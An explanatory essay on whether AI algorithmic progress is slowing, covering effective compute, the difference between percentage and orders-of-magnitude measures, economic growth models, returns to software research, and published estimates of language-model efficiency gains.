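# Is AI research progress slowing? Relative and absolute measures, and what they do to timeline forecasts

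## What relative and absolute progress mean

AI systems improve mainly because developers train them with more computation and because researchers find methods that get a more capable system from the same computation. Anyone forecasting when AI will reach some level of ability needs to estimate both effects and to know whether research progress is speeding up or slowing down. In 2025 a critic of the timeline model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research within a few years, claimed that research progress had slowed as a percentage of all progress while staying constant in absolute terms. Both parts of that claim can be true at once. Their implications for a forecast depend on which percentage the critic meant and on the units of the absolute figure.

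### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, or "compute". *AI software progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, includes better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms in the term, which is why some writers prefer "software progress".

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much compute it saves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines one algorithm as twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute. It cites an earlier study by Hernandez and Brown, who re-implemented published image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best system of 2012, had fallen by a factor of 44.

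If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a developer who uses as much compute as before gets a result that would once have required double. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a curve of capability against training compute that shifts to the left when methods improve. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, and effective compute is that gain multiplied by the physical compute. METR (2025), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, gives an example in which a later model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, so effective compute rises fourfold.

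Growth on this scale soon produces unwieldy numbers, so researchers count in orders of magnitude. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude, a factor of a hundred is two, and in general the number is the factor's base-10 logarithm. A doubling is about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so in METR's example hardware and algorithms contribute 0.3 each, or 0.6 in all. Researchers can speak of the "part" of progress that algorithms contribute only because logarithms turn a product into a sum.

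Effective compute always needs a reference point. Ho and colleagues start from the number of parameters in a model and the amount of data in its training set, let the effective value of each grow exponentially from a reference year Y₀, and use the fact that training compute is roughly proportional to their product. In simplified form the result is

C_eff = C × exp[g × (Y − Y₀)]

where C is physical compute, Y is the current year and g is the growth rate that algorithms supply. Their median estimate is that algorithms double effective compute every 8.4 months, which works out at a factor of 2.7, or 0.43 orders of magnitude, a year. The formula has a single g for the whole period. An estimate of this kind is an average over the years in the data, and a reader cannot take it as evidence that the rate held constant within them.

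*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) questions what a "level of performance" means in this definition, since the answer seems to depend on the benchmark. According to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), algorithmic progress also tends to look slower when the performance threshold is as low as AlexNet's than when it is higher. In a survey of forecasters, METR instead imagined a panel of experts who use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the relative economic value of two models. It allowed the hypothetical developers with old algorithms about three months to adapt them to the larger budget. The picture of a curve that slides left also assumes that the old and new curves are parallel. If a method saves more compute at large scale than at small scale, its efficiency gain can only be stated for a particular amount of compute.

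### Growth rates, increments and logarithms

The most familiar relative measure is the growth rate, the change in a quantity divided by its level. If a level goes from 100 to 110 to 120 over two years, it gains 10 each year, but the first gain is 10% and the second only 9.1%. If it keeps gaining 10 a year, the growth rate keeps falling towards zero. For the growth rate to stay at 10%, the gains would have to rise from 10 to 11 to 12.1, taking the level from 100 to 110, 121 and 133.1.

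That much is ordinary arithmetic. The trouble starts because people who study AI progress quote increments in logarithms as often as in raw quantities. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year, close to the rate that several estimates give for language models:

| Year | Efficiency (year 0 = 1) | Gain in raw efficiency | Percentage gain | Orders of magnitude since year 0 | Gain in orders of magnitude |
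|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 200% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 200% | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 200% | 1.43 | 0.48 |

In the same history, the raw gain triples each year, the percentage gain is constant, and the absolute gain in orders of magnitude is also constant. Someone who says that progress is "constant in absolute terms" may therefore be describing exponential growth, because a constant gain in orders of magnitude means that methods multiply efficiency by the same factor every year. A listener who thinks of 100, 110, 120 will take the claim to be much more pessimistic than it is.

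Writers on the subject usually avoid the ambiguity by quoting a factor per year or a halving time, the time in which the compute needed for a fixed result falls by half. Each can be converted into the other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on large language models, compares three published rates this way. Epoch AI's figure is a halving every 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, guesses about fourfold a year, which is a halving every 6 months. A separate estimate of threefold a year is a halving every 7½ months. When the halving time is steady, raw efficiency grows by a constant factor each year and its logarithm rises by a constant amount. Progress is slowing, in these terms, when the halving time gets longer.

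### Where a percentage means something

The growth rate of the logarithm itself is a poor measure of whether progress is slowing, because it depends on the year the count starts. In the table, the running total of orders of magnitude rises from 0.48 to 0.95 and then to 1.43, an increase of 100% followed by one of 50%, which looks like a sharp slowdown. If the count had started one year earlier, the same research would have taken the total from 0.95 to 1.43 and then to 1.91, increases of 50% and 33%.

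Measurement theory distinguishes ratio scales from interval scales. On a ratio scale, such as weight or length, zero means there is none of the thing, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank whatever the unit. On an interval scale, the steps are equal but the zero point is arbitrary, so differences are meaningful but percentages of the level are not. For example, going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius does not double the heat, since the same change in Fahrenheit is only from 50 to 68.

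Raw effective compute is on a ratio scale, so changing the reference year multiplies every value by the same constant and leaves percentage changes as they were. Its logarithm is on an interval scale, where changing the reference year adds a constant to every value and so alters every percentage change. A percentage growth rate computed from cumulative orders of magnitude will fall even when effective compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, because the same yearly increase is divided by a growing total.

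The same caution applies to measures of capability. For the capability axis of its curves, *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests either the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, or the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. A time horizon in minutes has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that it doubled. A rise in the index from 150 to 165 is a gain of 15 points, but calling it a 10% improvement isn't meaningful because the index has no true zero.

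The one exception is the *gain* in orders of magnitude over a year, which has a true zero when there is no progress. Ratios of yearly gains are therefore sound, unlike ratios of logarithmic levels. A year that adds 0.6 orders of magnitude adds twice as much as a year that adds 0.3, whichever reference year is used. The other two relative measures depend on this exception.

### The share of progress that algorithms supply

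The percentage in the critic's claim is the share of total progress in effective compute that comes from better algorithms. The rest comes from more physical compute. If algorithms add *a* orders of magnitude a year and physical compute adds *c*, the share from algorithms is *a* / (*a* + *c*).

Suppose algorithms add 0.5 orders of magnitude of progress every year, while growth in training compute rises from 0.3 to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. The algorithmic share of progress falls from 62.5% (0.5 out of 0.8) to about 45% (0.5 out of 1.1), even though research has not slowed. Researchers still multiply efficiency by 3.2 every year, but developers have gone from doubling their training compute annually to quadrupling it. Total progress has sped up from a factor of 6.3 a year to one of 12.6.

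The share can mislead in the other direction too. If growth in compute then drops to 0.1 orders of magnitude a year and algorithmic progress falls to 0.4, the share rises to 80% even though both sources of progress are slowing. The share measures where progress comes from. Judging whether research is slowing requires *a* itself, which can rise, fall or stay the same while the share falls.

Shares are also hard to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year, or 0.61 orders of magnitude. For software progress, including gains made after a model's initial training, *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives its author's personal best guess, not an official Epoch AI estimate, of around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Together, these figures give an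 algorithmic share of 62%, or 33% and 73% at the ends of the interval. The combination is rough because the two figures come from different methods and cover different periods. Still, the drop of about 17 percentage points in the worked example is much smaller than the width of that range, so establishing a real fall of similar size would require much better measurements.

The division also assumes that the two sources of progress are separate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence that much of the measured gain from algorithms may result from larger compute budgets, because a few innovations save more compute as models grow. If so, part of *a* depends on *c*, and how much of their joint effect to credit to research is a matter of convention.

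### The pace against a baseline

The remaining relative measure compares the pace of progress with the pace at another time or under other conditions. If algorithms add 0.6 orders of magnitude a year now and added 0.5 in 2024, the multiplier is 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2. Improvements that took twelve months at the 2024 pace now take ten.

In *Timelines Forecast*, one of the forecasts that accompany *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) use a baseline of this sort. They first forecast when AI systems will reach a near-ceiling score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. They then estimate how many months of work, "at the 2024 rate of AI progress", separate that point from an AI that can do the coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, only faster and more cheaply. A multiplier converts those months into calendar time, and the result depends on whether it applies to algorithmic progress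 alone or to all progress. Jurkovic assumes that algorithmic progress made up half of all AI progress in 2024. If so, and if compute growth stays the same, making algorithmic progress 1.2 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.1 times as fast. An 18-month gap then shrinks to a little over 16 months, rather than the 15 it would take if all progress were 1.2 times as fast.

A multiplier on the pace of progress applies to the logarithm, so it changes the raw numbers by more than it seems to. METR's survey, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, defined a threefold acceleration as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least the same factor as it did in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. Suppose, for round numbers, that effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, or a millionfold in total. A threefold acceleration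 would then require a millionfold rise in two years, or a thousandfold a year. A reader who took "three times faster" to mean thirtyfold a year would expect a 900-fold rise over the two years, which is too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

The baseline can also be a hypothetical company rather than a past year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines an AI R&D progress multiplier as the number of weeks a company without the help of recent AI systems would need to match one week of algorithmic progress with that help. A multiplier of 5 means that one week with the help yields as much progress as five weeks without it. The paper sets the size of the hypothetical company's human workforce by projecting past growth, because if the comparison used a company's actual staff, the multiplier would jump whenever the company dismissed researchers whom AI had made redundant,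 even if the AI hadn't changed.

The two kinds of multiplier can have different values. Suppose algorithms added 0.5 orders of magnitude in 2024 and add 0.5 again some years later, but good ideas have become harder to find, and researchers without AI would now manage only 0.4. AI has then sped up research by a factor of 1.25 relative to unaided humans, but the multiplier relative to 2024 is exactly 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland deliberately leave these diminishing returns out of their multiplier, partly because the obvious ways to include them are very sensitive to whether one takes the logarithm of the chosen metric. Their multiplier measures only AI's contribution, so it can rise every year while the pace of research stays flat or falls.

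## What growth theory predicts: steady percentages, steady increments or decline

Economists have long disagreed about whether a constant number of researchers can raise an industry's productivity by the same percentage every year, by the same amount every year, or by a shrinking amount. This matters for AI because research budgets have grown so fast that progress could look steady even if each unit of effort achieved much less than it once did.

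### One equation, several predictions

Most of the competing theories are special cases of an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, treat it as a general model of how research improves a technology:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the level of productivity or efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. The exponent λ determines how much a larger effort helps at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, the speedup is smaller because researchers partly duplicate each other's work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. The exponent β determines how much harder further progress becomes as A rises.

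In Paul Romer's 1990 model, β is 0 and λ is 1, so past discoveries don't affect how hard the next percentage gain is. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, illustrate the model with an economy that grows at 3% a year. It could keep growing at 3% forever with the same research effort, and would grow at 6% if it doubled that effort. Jones objected that research effort in the real economy had risen dramatically while productivity growth had stayed roughly constant.

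In his own model, which economists call semi-endogenous growth, β is above 0, so each percentage gain takes more effort than the last. Growth falls towards zero if effort stays constant, and steady growth requires ever more researchers. If effort grows at a steady rate g, the growth rate of A settles at λg/β, the only rate at which difficulty (A^β) rises as fast as effort (E^λ). Romer later changed his mind and, in a 2018 interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, accepted that some kind of diminishing returns must offset the huge increase in the number of researchers.

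In another special case, β = 1, the As on the two sides of the equation cancel, leaving dA/dt = θE^λ. Constant effort then adds a constant amount to productivity each year, which economists call additive growth. In the table below, every case starts at A = 1 with an initial growth rate of 10% a year, and effort stays constant for ten years.

| β | A after 10 years | Growth rate after 10 years | Yearly gain after 10 years (0.10 at the start) |
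|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 10% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 6.7% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 3.3% | 0.06 |

With β at 0.5, progress slows by a third in percentage terms while the yearly gain rises by half.

### Moore's law and the units of ideas

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, supply the best-known evidence for Jones's side. They define research productivity as a ratio:

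research productivity = growth rate of A / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is measured as spending on research and development divided by researchers' wages, so a less talented recruit, who is therefore paid less, should count for less.

Their most famous example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The growth rate held steady at about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, but sustaining it took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by the same factor. For the United States as a whole, they conclude that research effort must double every 13 years to keep the economy growing at the same rate.

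In case studies like this one, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had also risen steeply for individual products. This answers a defence of Romer's model, whose supporters had suggested that a growing economy spreads its researchers over more products, so that effort per product, and with it the growth of each product, might stay constant. If so, national statistics would show research productivity falling even though it had not fallen in any single industry.

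Guzey and colleagues object that the result depends on measuring output in percentages. The yearly increase in transistors per chip was about 1.16 million times as large in 2014 as in 1971, with only 18 times as many researchers. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors to a chip instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity would have risen by a factor of 64,197. The transistor counts alone fit both assumptions, because a growing number of ideas per year that each add a fixed number of transistors can produce the same curve as a constant number of ideas per year that each add a fixed percentage.

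They also give a made-up example with a constant number of wheat researchers. Yields start at 100 bushels an acre in 1970, and their growth rate falls gradually from 3% a year to 2% by 2010. Research productivity has fallen by a third if it is measured by percentage growth, but it has risen by 80% if it is measured in bushels, because the yearly gain has gone from 3 bushels an acre to 5.4.

Another complaint is that the units of measurement are inconsistent. For medical research, Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved instead of percentage growth in life expectancy, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues argue that choosing the unit to suit the historical trend makes output steady by construction. Any increase in the number of researchers must then appear as a fall in their productivity.

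Bloom and his co-authors replied in September 2021. They agreed that ideas have no natural unit, and said they had concentrated on exponential growth because it underlies more than a century of rising living standards. They argued that if some industries have grown only linearly while their research effort grew exponentially, their case is stronger, because exponential growth must be even harder to achieve in those industries. They also asked whether anyone believed that the number of researchers working on Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 as in 2005.

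The reply succeeds on the narrower question of whether a constant number of researchers can sustain constant exponential growth. Guzey and colleagues concede that the unit of an idea is irrelevant to that question, which is also the one that matters for AI forecasts, since they count progress in orders of magnitude or halving times. Their objection does rule out the broader reading that researchers are running out of good ideas, because the data don't show whether there are fewer ideas or each idea adds a smaller percentage. The figure of 18 also depends on wages reflecting talent. Guzey and colleagues doubt that they do, and suggest that the chip industry may have lost many of its best people to software.

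### Growth by equal amounts

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, challenges the assumption that productivity grows exponentially. He studies total factor productivity, the part of economic output that measured labour and capital do not account for. If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, he finds that it has since risen by about 0.0245 every year. The growth rate therefore fell from 2.45% at the start to about half that after 40 years and about 1% after 60. On this account, economists saw a slowdown because they expected a constant percentage, although the yearly gain had stayed the same.

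Philippon compares the two models by imagining two forecasters who know the data only up to 1983. One extrapolates a constant percentage (the exponential model) and the other a constant increment (the additive model). Both models fit the years before 1983 about equally well, but the additive model predicts productivity from 1984 to 2019 much better. Across 23 countries between 1890 and 2019, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts have errors 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's. Philippon warns that a good fit to past data is a poor test, and that at ordinary rates of productivity growth it takes at least ten years of forecasts to tell the models apart.

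The models differ in how much past discoveries help later ones. Under additive growth, a one-off burst of research permanently raises productivity by a fixed amount. Under exponential growth, later research multiplies the gain, so its absolute size grows without limit. Philippon considers what would have happened if the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier. Under the exponential model, total factor productivity today would be 58% higher and labour productivity would be twice as high. Under the additive model, total factor productivity would be only about 10% higher, which he finds far more plausible.

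Newer work supports Philippon on the recent American data. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that their statistical method selects the additive model even when they give it a low initial probability. The case is weaker over longer periods. A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear*, an online forum thread, cites a critique that finds exponential curves fit longer trends better in a fair comparison, and that the straight line's advantage in recent data comes more from assumptions about random errors. Philippon's long-run account also needs the yearly increment to change in the late 1600s, around 1830 and around 1930, and a series of increasingly steep straight lines can look much like an exponential curve.

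Additive growth does not plausibly describe raw efficiency in AI. Ho and colleagues' median estimate is that efficiency rises 2.7-fold a year, which compounds to a factor of about 20,000 over ten years. To achieve that gain in equal yearly increments, researchers would have had to raise efficiency about 2,000-fold in the first year and by only 11% in the last. Equal increments are plausible only if efficiency is measured in orders of magnitude.

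### Cumulative effort and software

For AI software, A is algorithmic efficiency. If λ is 1, the Jones equation has a simple solution in which A is proportional to K^(1/β), where K is the field's cumulative research effort. Every doubling of K multiplies efficiency by the same factor.

Suppose a field has accumulated 100 researcher-years of work. The next doubling takes another 100 researcher-years, the one after that takes 200, and the next takes 400. With a constant staff of 100, those doublings take one, two and four years, so progress measured in orders of magnitude keeps slowing. If the staff doubles each time the accumulated work doubles, every doubling takes one year and the pace is steady.

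Philippon describes the same pattern in a footnote on why productivity might rise in equal steps. If productivity is the logarithm of accumulated knowledge, exponentially growing research raises productivity by a constant amount each year. One possible reason for this logarithmic relationship, which he takes from Jones, is that researchers draw ideas at random from an exponential distribution and only the best idea so far counts. If the number of draws grows exponentially, the best draw improves linearly.

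This law therefore predicts a constant gain in orders of magnitude, the most natural meaning of the critic's "constant in absolute terms", for a field whose research effort grows at a steady rate. Research still becomes less productive, because each order of magnitude takes more effort than the one before. The pace would fall if effort grew more slowly, even if no laboratory cut its staff.

The key quantity is the returns parameter, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the Jones equation, r equals λ/β. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains that r is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency. When effort has grown steadily for long enough, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, which gives researchers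 a rough way to estimate it.

Research productivity can fall steeply even when r is high. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold over 43 years, or about 7% a year, while transistor counts grew about 35% a year. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of about 5, even though the percentage growth per researcher fell by a factor of 18.

### Why the threshold is 1

If AI systems took over the research, the effort going into better software would itself depend on how good the software was. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* models the extreme case, in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. Research effort is then E = cA, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same machines do twice as much research. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

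(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, because each improvement adds more than enough research to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas increases faster than the automated workforce expands, and the growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential.

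For example, if λ is 1 and r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before, so an unlimited number of doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first. If r is 0.83 instead, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, although efficiency never stops improving.

Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that r falls as software approaches the limits of what a given amount of computation can do. Under that assumption, even an accelerating process eventually slows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI could fully automate AI R&D, developers could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Progress would then be much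 faster than now whatever the value of r, but whether it kept accelerating would depend on the balance between the feedback loop and diminishing returns.

### Estimates of r

The most detailed estimate comes from chess. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared system, so Epoch AI could use the number of tests as a measure of research effort. To measure output, it converted each gain in playing strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gain. The resulting r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Two standard errors either way gives a range of 0.53 to 1.13, which spans the threshold.

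Epoch AI also estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and programs that solve logic problems. The median estimate is above 1 in all four, but none is statistically significant. For each field, the researchers could only compare an average rate of efficiency growth with the number of people publishing on the subject, which amounts to a single data point, so they put more weight on chess. For the whole American economy, they cite an r of about 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues and get about 0.25 when they repeat the calculation. Software research seems to have much better returns than research in general, but these data are too weak to show whether r is above 1.

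Some of the estimates also measure a different kind of efficiency from the one in the feedback loop. The loop depends on how much compute AI systems need to *run*, since that determines how many automated researchers a fixed stock of computers can support. The computer vision figure is about the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning figure is about how much experience a system needs to learn.

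The choice of input is an even bigger problem. Suppose efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, a continuous rate of about 1.0. If effort is measured only by the number of researchers, and that number grows at a rate of 0.5, r is 2. If effort is measured by computation for experiments, and that quadruples every year (a rate of about 1.4), r is 0.7. The same record of progress can therefore put r above or below the threshold. The output measure matters as well. If efficiency doubled only every 16 months, the calculation that counts researchers would give an r of about 1.

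Erdil and colleagues describe a similar problem with narrow and broad counts of researchers. In a new field, the number of people working on the leading projects can grow much faster than the wider research community, because it starts from a lower base. A narrow count then gives a lower r. They report that often no available measure of input explains past progress significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect, so it is hard to choose a measure by how well it fits the history.

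Epoch AI's model assumes that thinking alone drives progress, but real AI research also needs computation to test ideas. Hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, which may be a sign that software research depends on better hardware. *Estimating the Substitutability Between Compute and Cognitive Labor* explains that if extra research labour is a poor substitute for experiments, a fixed stock of computers caps effective research effort, however many automated researchers there are. An r above 1 would then not be enough for growth to keep accelerating.

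### A lasting rise in effort and a fading rise in pace

The same law also applies before full automation. If AI tools double a field's effective research effort and then improve no further, the pace of progress doubles only at first.

To see why, keep λ at 1 and measure the pace of progress by the growth rate of efficiency:

pace = r × E / K

If effort has grown at a steady rate g for a long time, cumulative effort K equals E/g and the pace is r × g. At g = 0.5, which means that effort grows by a factor of 1.65 a year, K is worth only two years of effort at the current level. Now let effort double overnight from its starting level E₀ and go on growing at the same rate as before. After t years, the flow of effort and the accumulated total are

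E = 2E₀ × e^(gt)

K = (E₀/g) × (2e^(gt) − 1)

Dividing the new pace by the old one gives

pace relative to baseline = 2 / (2 − e^(−gt))

When effort doubles, the ratio is initially 2 because the accumulated total has not yet changed. The total then grows faster than before, each further doubling of it takes more work, and the ratio falls towards 1. The value of r cancels out, so the result holds whether returns are high or low. The table compares this case with two others that start from the same position. Its figures illustrate the equation and are not measurements of AI research.

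| Years after the change | Effort doubles once, then grows at 0.5 a year as before | Effort stops growing | Growth rate of effort rises from 0.5 to 1.0 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.50 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.33 | 1.96 |

The one-off doubling still has a lasting benefit. Cumulative effort eventually becomes twice as large as it would have been, which puts the field about 1.4 years ahead of its old path. Most of that lead builds up early, including about eight months in the first year.

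Other assumptions change how quickly the boost fades. If effort had been growing at only 0.2 a year, the pace would still be 1.29 times baseline after four years, because the old total would be larger relative to the yearly flow and would take longer to double. Now suppose effort grows at 0.5 a year, but researchers get in each other's way and λ is 0.5. The pace then rises by a factor of only 1.41 at first, but is still 1.12 times baseline after four years.

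Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI R&D progress multiplier leaves out diminishing returns, so in the first case it would stay at 2 even after the pace of progress had fallen back to 1.07 times its old level. A forecast that multiplied the old pace by 2 in every later year would therefore predict advances too early.

AI assistance that keeps improving is closer to the last column, where the growth rate of effort rises and the pace climbs towards twice its old level. Some later timeline models use this law for that reason, so their speed of research depends on how fast AI assistance is growing as well as on how large it already is.

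## Statistical estimates of algorithmic progress and its share

Growth theory describes how the pace of research might change, but a forecaster also needs to know what the pace has been. Most published figures come from statistical studies of released models. The central estimates are that algorithms become several times more efficient each year, but the exact rate varies widely between estimates, and therefore so does the share of total progress credited to research.

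### How researchers infer the rate

Every estimate starts from a list of models, with a release date, an amount of training compute and a test score for each. The simplest method is to choose a score and plot how the least compute needed to reach it falls over time. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 survey from Epoch AI, calls this the "lines on a graph" approach and warns that each line is often based on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points would imply that algorithms improve 5¹²-fold, or 244 million-fold, a year.

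As in computer vision, progress looks faster when the target score is demanding. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes this to the enormous amount of compute that early models might have needed to reach such a score.

The alternative is to fit one formula to all the models together. In its simplest form, the formula is

score = k × log₁₀(compute) + m × (years since the start)

and the calculation has three steps:

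1. Estimate k, the gain from ten times as much compute with the same methods.
2. Estimate m, the gain from a year of better methods with the same compute.
3. Divide m by k to get yearly algorithmic progress in orders of magnitude.

If ten times the compute adds 10 points to a score and a year of research adds 5, a year of research improves the score as much as half an order of magnitude more compute. The compute needed for a fixed score then falls by a factor of 3.2 a year.

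### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues used the formula method in their 2024 study, the source of the 8.4-month doubling time. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard sets of text, and had enough information to use about 231 of them. Their measure of performance was loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text more accurately. They started from a known scaling law, which in simplified form is

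L = A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. They then replaced N and D with their effective values, so that the formula predicts a lower loss for a later model of the same size trained on the same amount of data. The growth rates that best fit the results give the rate of algorithmic progress.

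They compared about 90 versions of the formula by checking how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the doubling time, or progress of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. Pooling the ten best versions widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. Epoch AI reports a later recalculation with updated data, which gives a central estimate of threefold a year and an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

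The study covers only pre-training, when a model first learns to predict text, so it misses gains from later training in reasoning or following instructions. It also can't separate better algorithms from better data. The formula assumes smooth growth, but a single invention accounts for a good part of the total. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, saved as much compute as nearly two years of average progress. The retraining experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggest that the gains are even more concentrated.

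### Why the algorithmic share fell

Ho and colleagues calculate that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 22,000, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Algorithms therefore account for 4.3 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude of combined growth, or 42%. The 22,000-fold figure is an extrapolation, and they note that no pair of models in their data shows a compute saving nearly that large.

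They also calculated the share using Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing credit among factors that work together. The method adds the factors (larger models, more data and more efficient use of each) in every possible order and averages how much each one reduces the predicted error. On this measure, algorithms account for only 5% to 40% of the gains. Their share is about 41% between a 2012 model and a 2016 one, 19% between the 2012 model and GPT-3, and 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. They conclude that the relative contribution of algorithms has shrunk over time, at least among models close to the state of the art.

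This closely resembles the critic's claim that research progress had slowed as a percentage of all progress. It is a plausible source for the claim, but the resemblance doesn't show that the critic relied on it.

The falling share in these figures cannot reflect slower research, because the preferred formula holds the rate of algorithmic progress constant. Ho and colleagues attribute the fall to investment in compute growing faster than algorithms improved. They also considered whether advances after the transformer mattered less, or whether innovation was in general decline. To test these alternatives, they let the rate change once, in a cutoff year between 2016 and 2020. The median estimate of progress was faster after every cutoff, though the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They describe the test as statistically underpowered, so it could easily have missed a moderate change in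 either direction.

The paper is thus compatible with both halves of the critic's claim, but it directly supports only the falling share.

### A common scale for benchmarks

Models soon reach the top score on most benchmarks, so newer estimates can't rely on a single test to cover a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and estimates both on one scale. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of this method for its Capabilities Index.

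To find the rate of algorithmic progress, they related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The value of k was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Calculating b for every model then showed that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. Matching a year's improvement in algorithms and data through compute alone would therefore take about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

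The weak point is k, which rests on only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives progress of about 4-fold a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold, and the full range of estimates runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold. The central estimate changes to 9-fold if the analysis follows the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable ones.

Epoch AI gets a somewhat lower figure from a simple comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much later OpenAI model. Both used the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a widely used benchmark. The difference implies progress of two- to fivefold a year.

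### Catching up is easier than leading

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives the highest of the recent estimates, but it measures something different from the others: how quickly developers reduce the compute needed for a capability that another model has already reached. It takes models from 2023 to 2025 and sets score thresholds five points apart on an index of ten benchmarks. For each threshold, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. In an average that weights the thresholds by the author's judgement, it falls about 60-fold.

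Individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. In the comments on the full post, one reader argued that such a wide spread makes the method unreliable, and suspected that two models with poor algorithms and very large compute budgets, Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, were largely responsible for the result. When the author removed both, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the reader withdrew that objection. The median is probably the safer summary. Overall, the author expects 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

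Even a perfect measurement of catch-up would not give the rate of progress at the frontier. One reason is that developers can use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Studies usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so distillation appears as a huge gain in efficiency. But the large model had to be trained first, and developers don't learn how to build a better one with the same budget by imitating it. Catching up is also easier because followers know that the capability is achievable, and sometimes how the leader achieved it.

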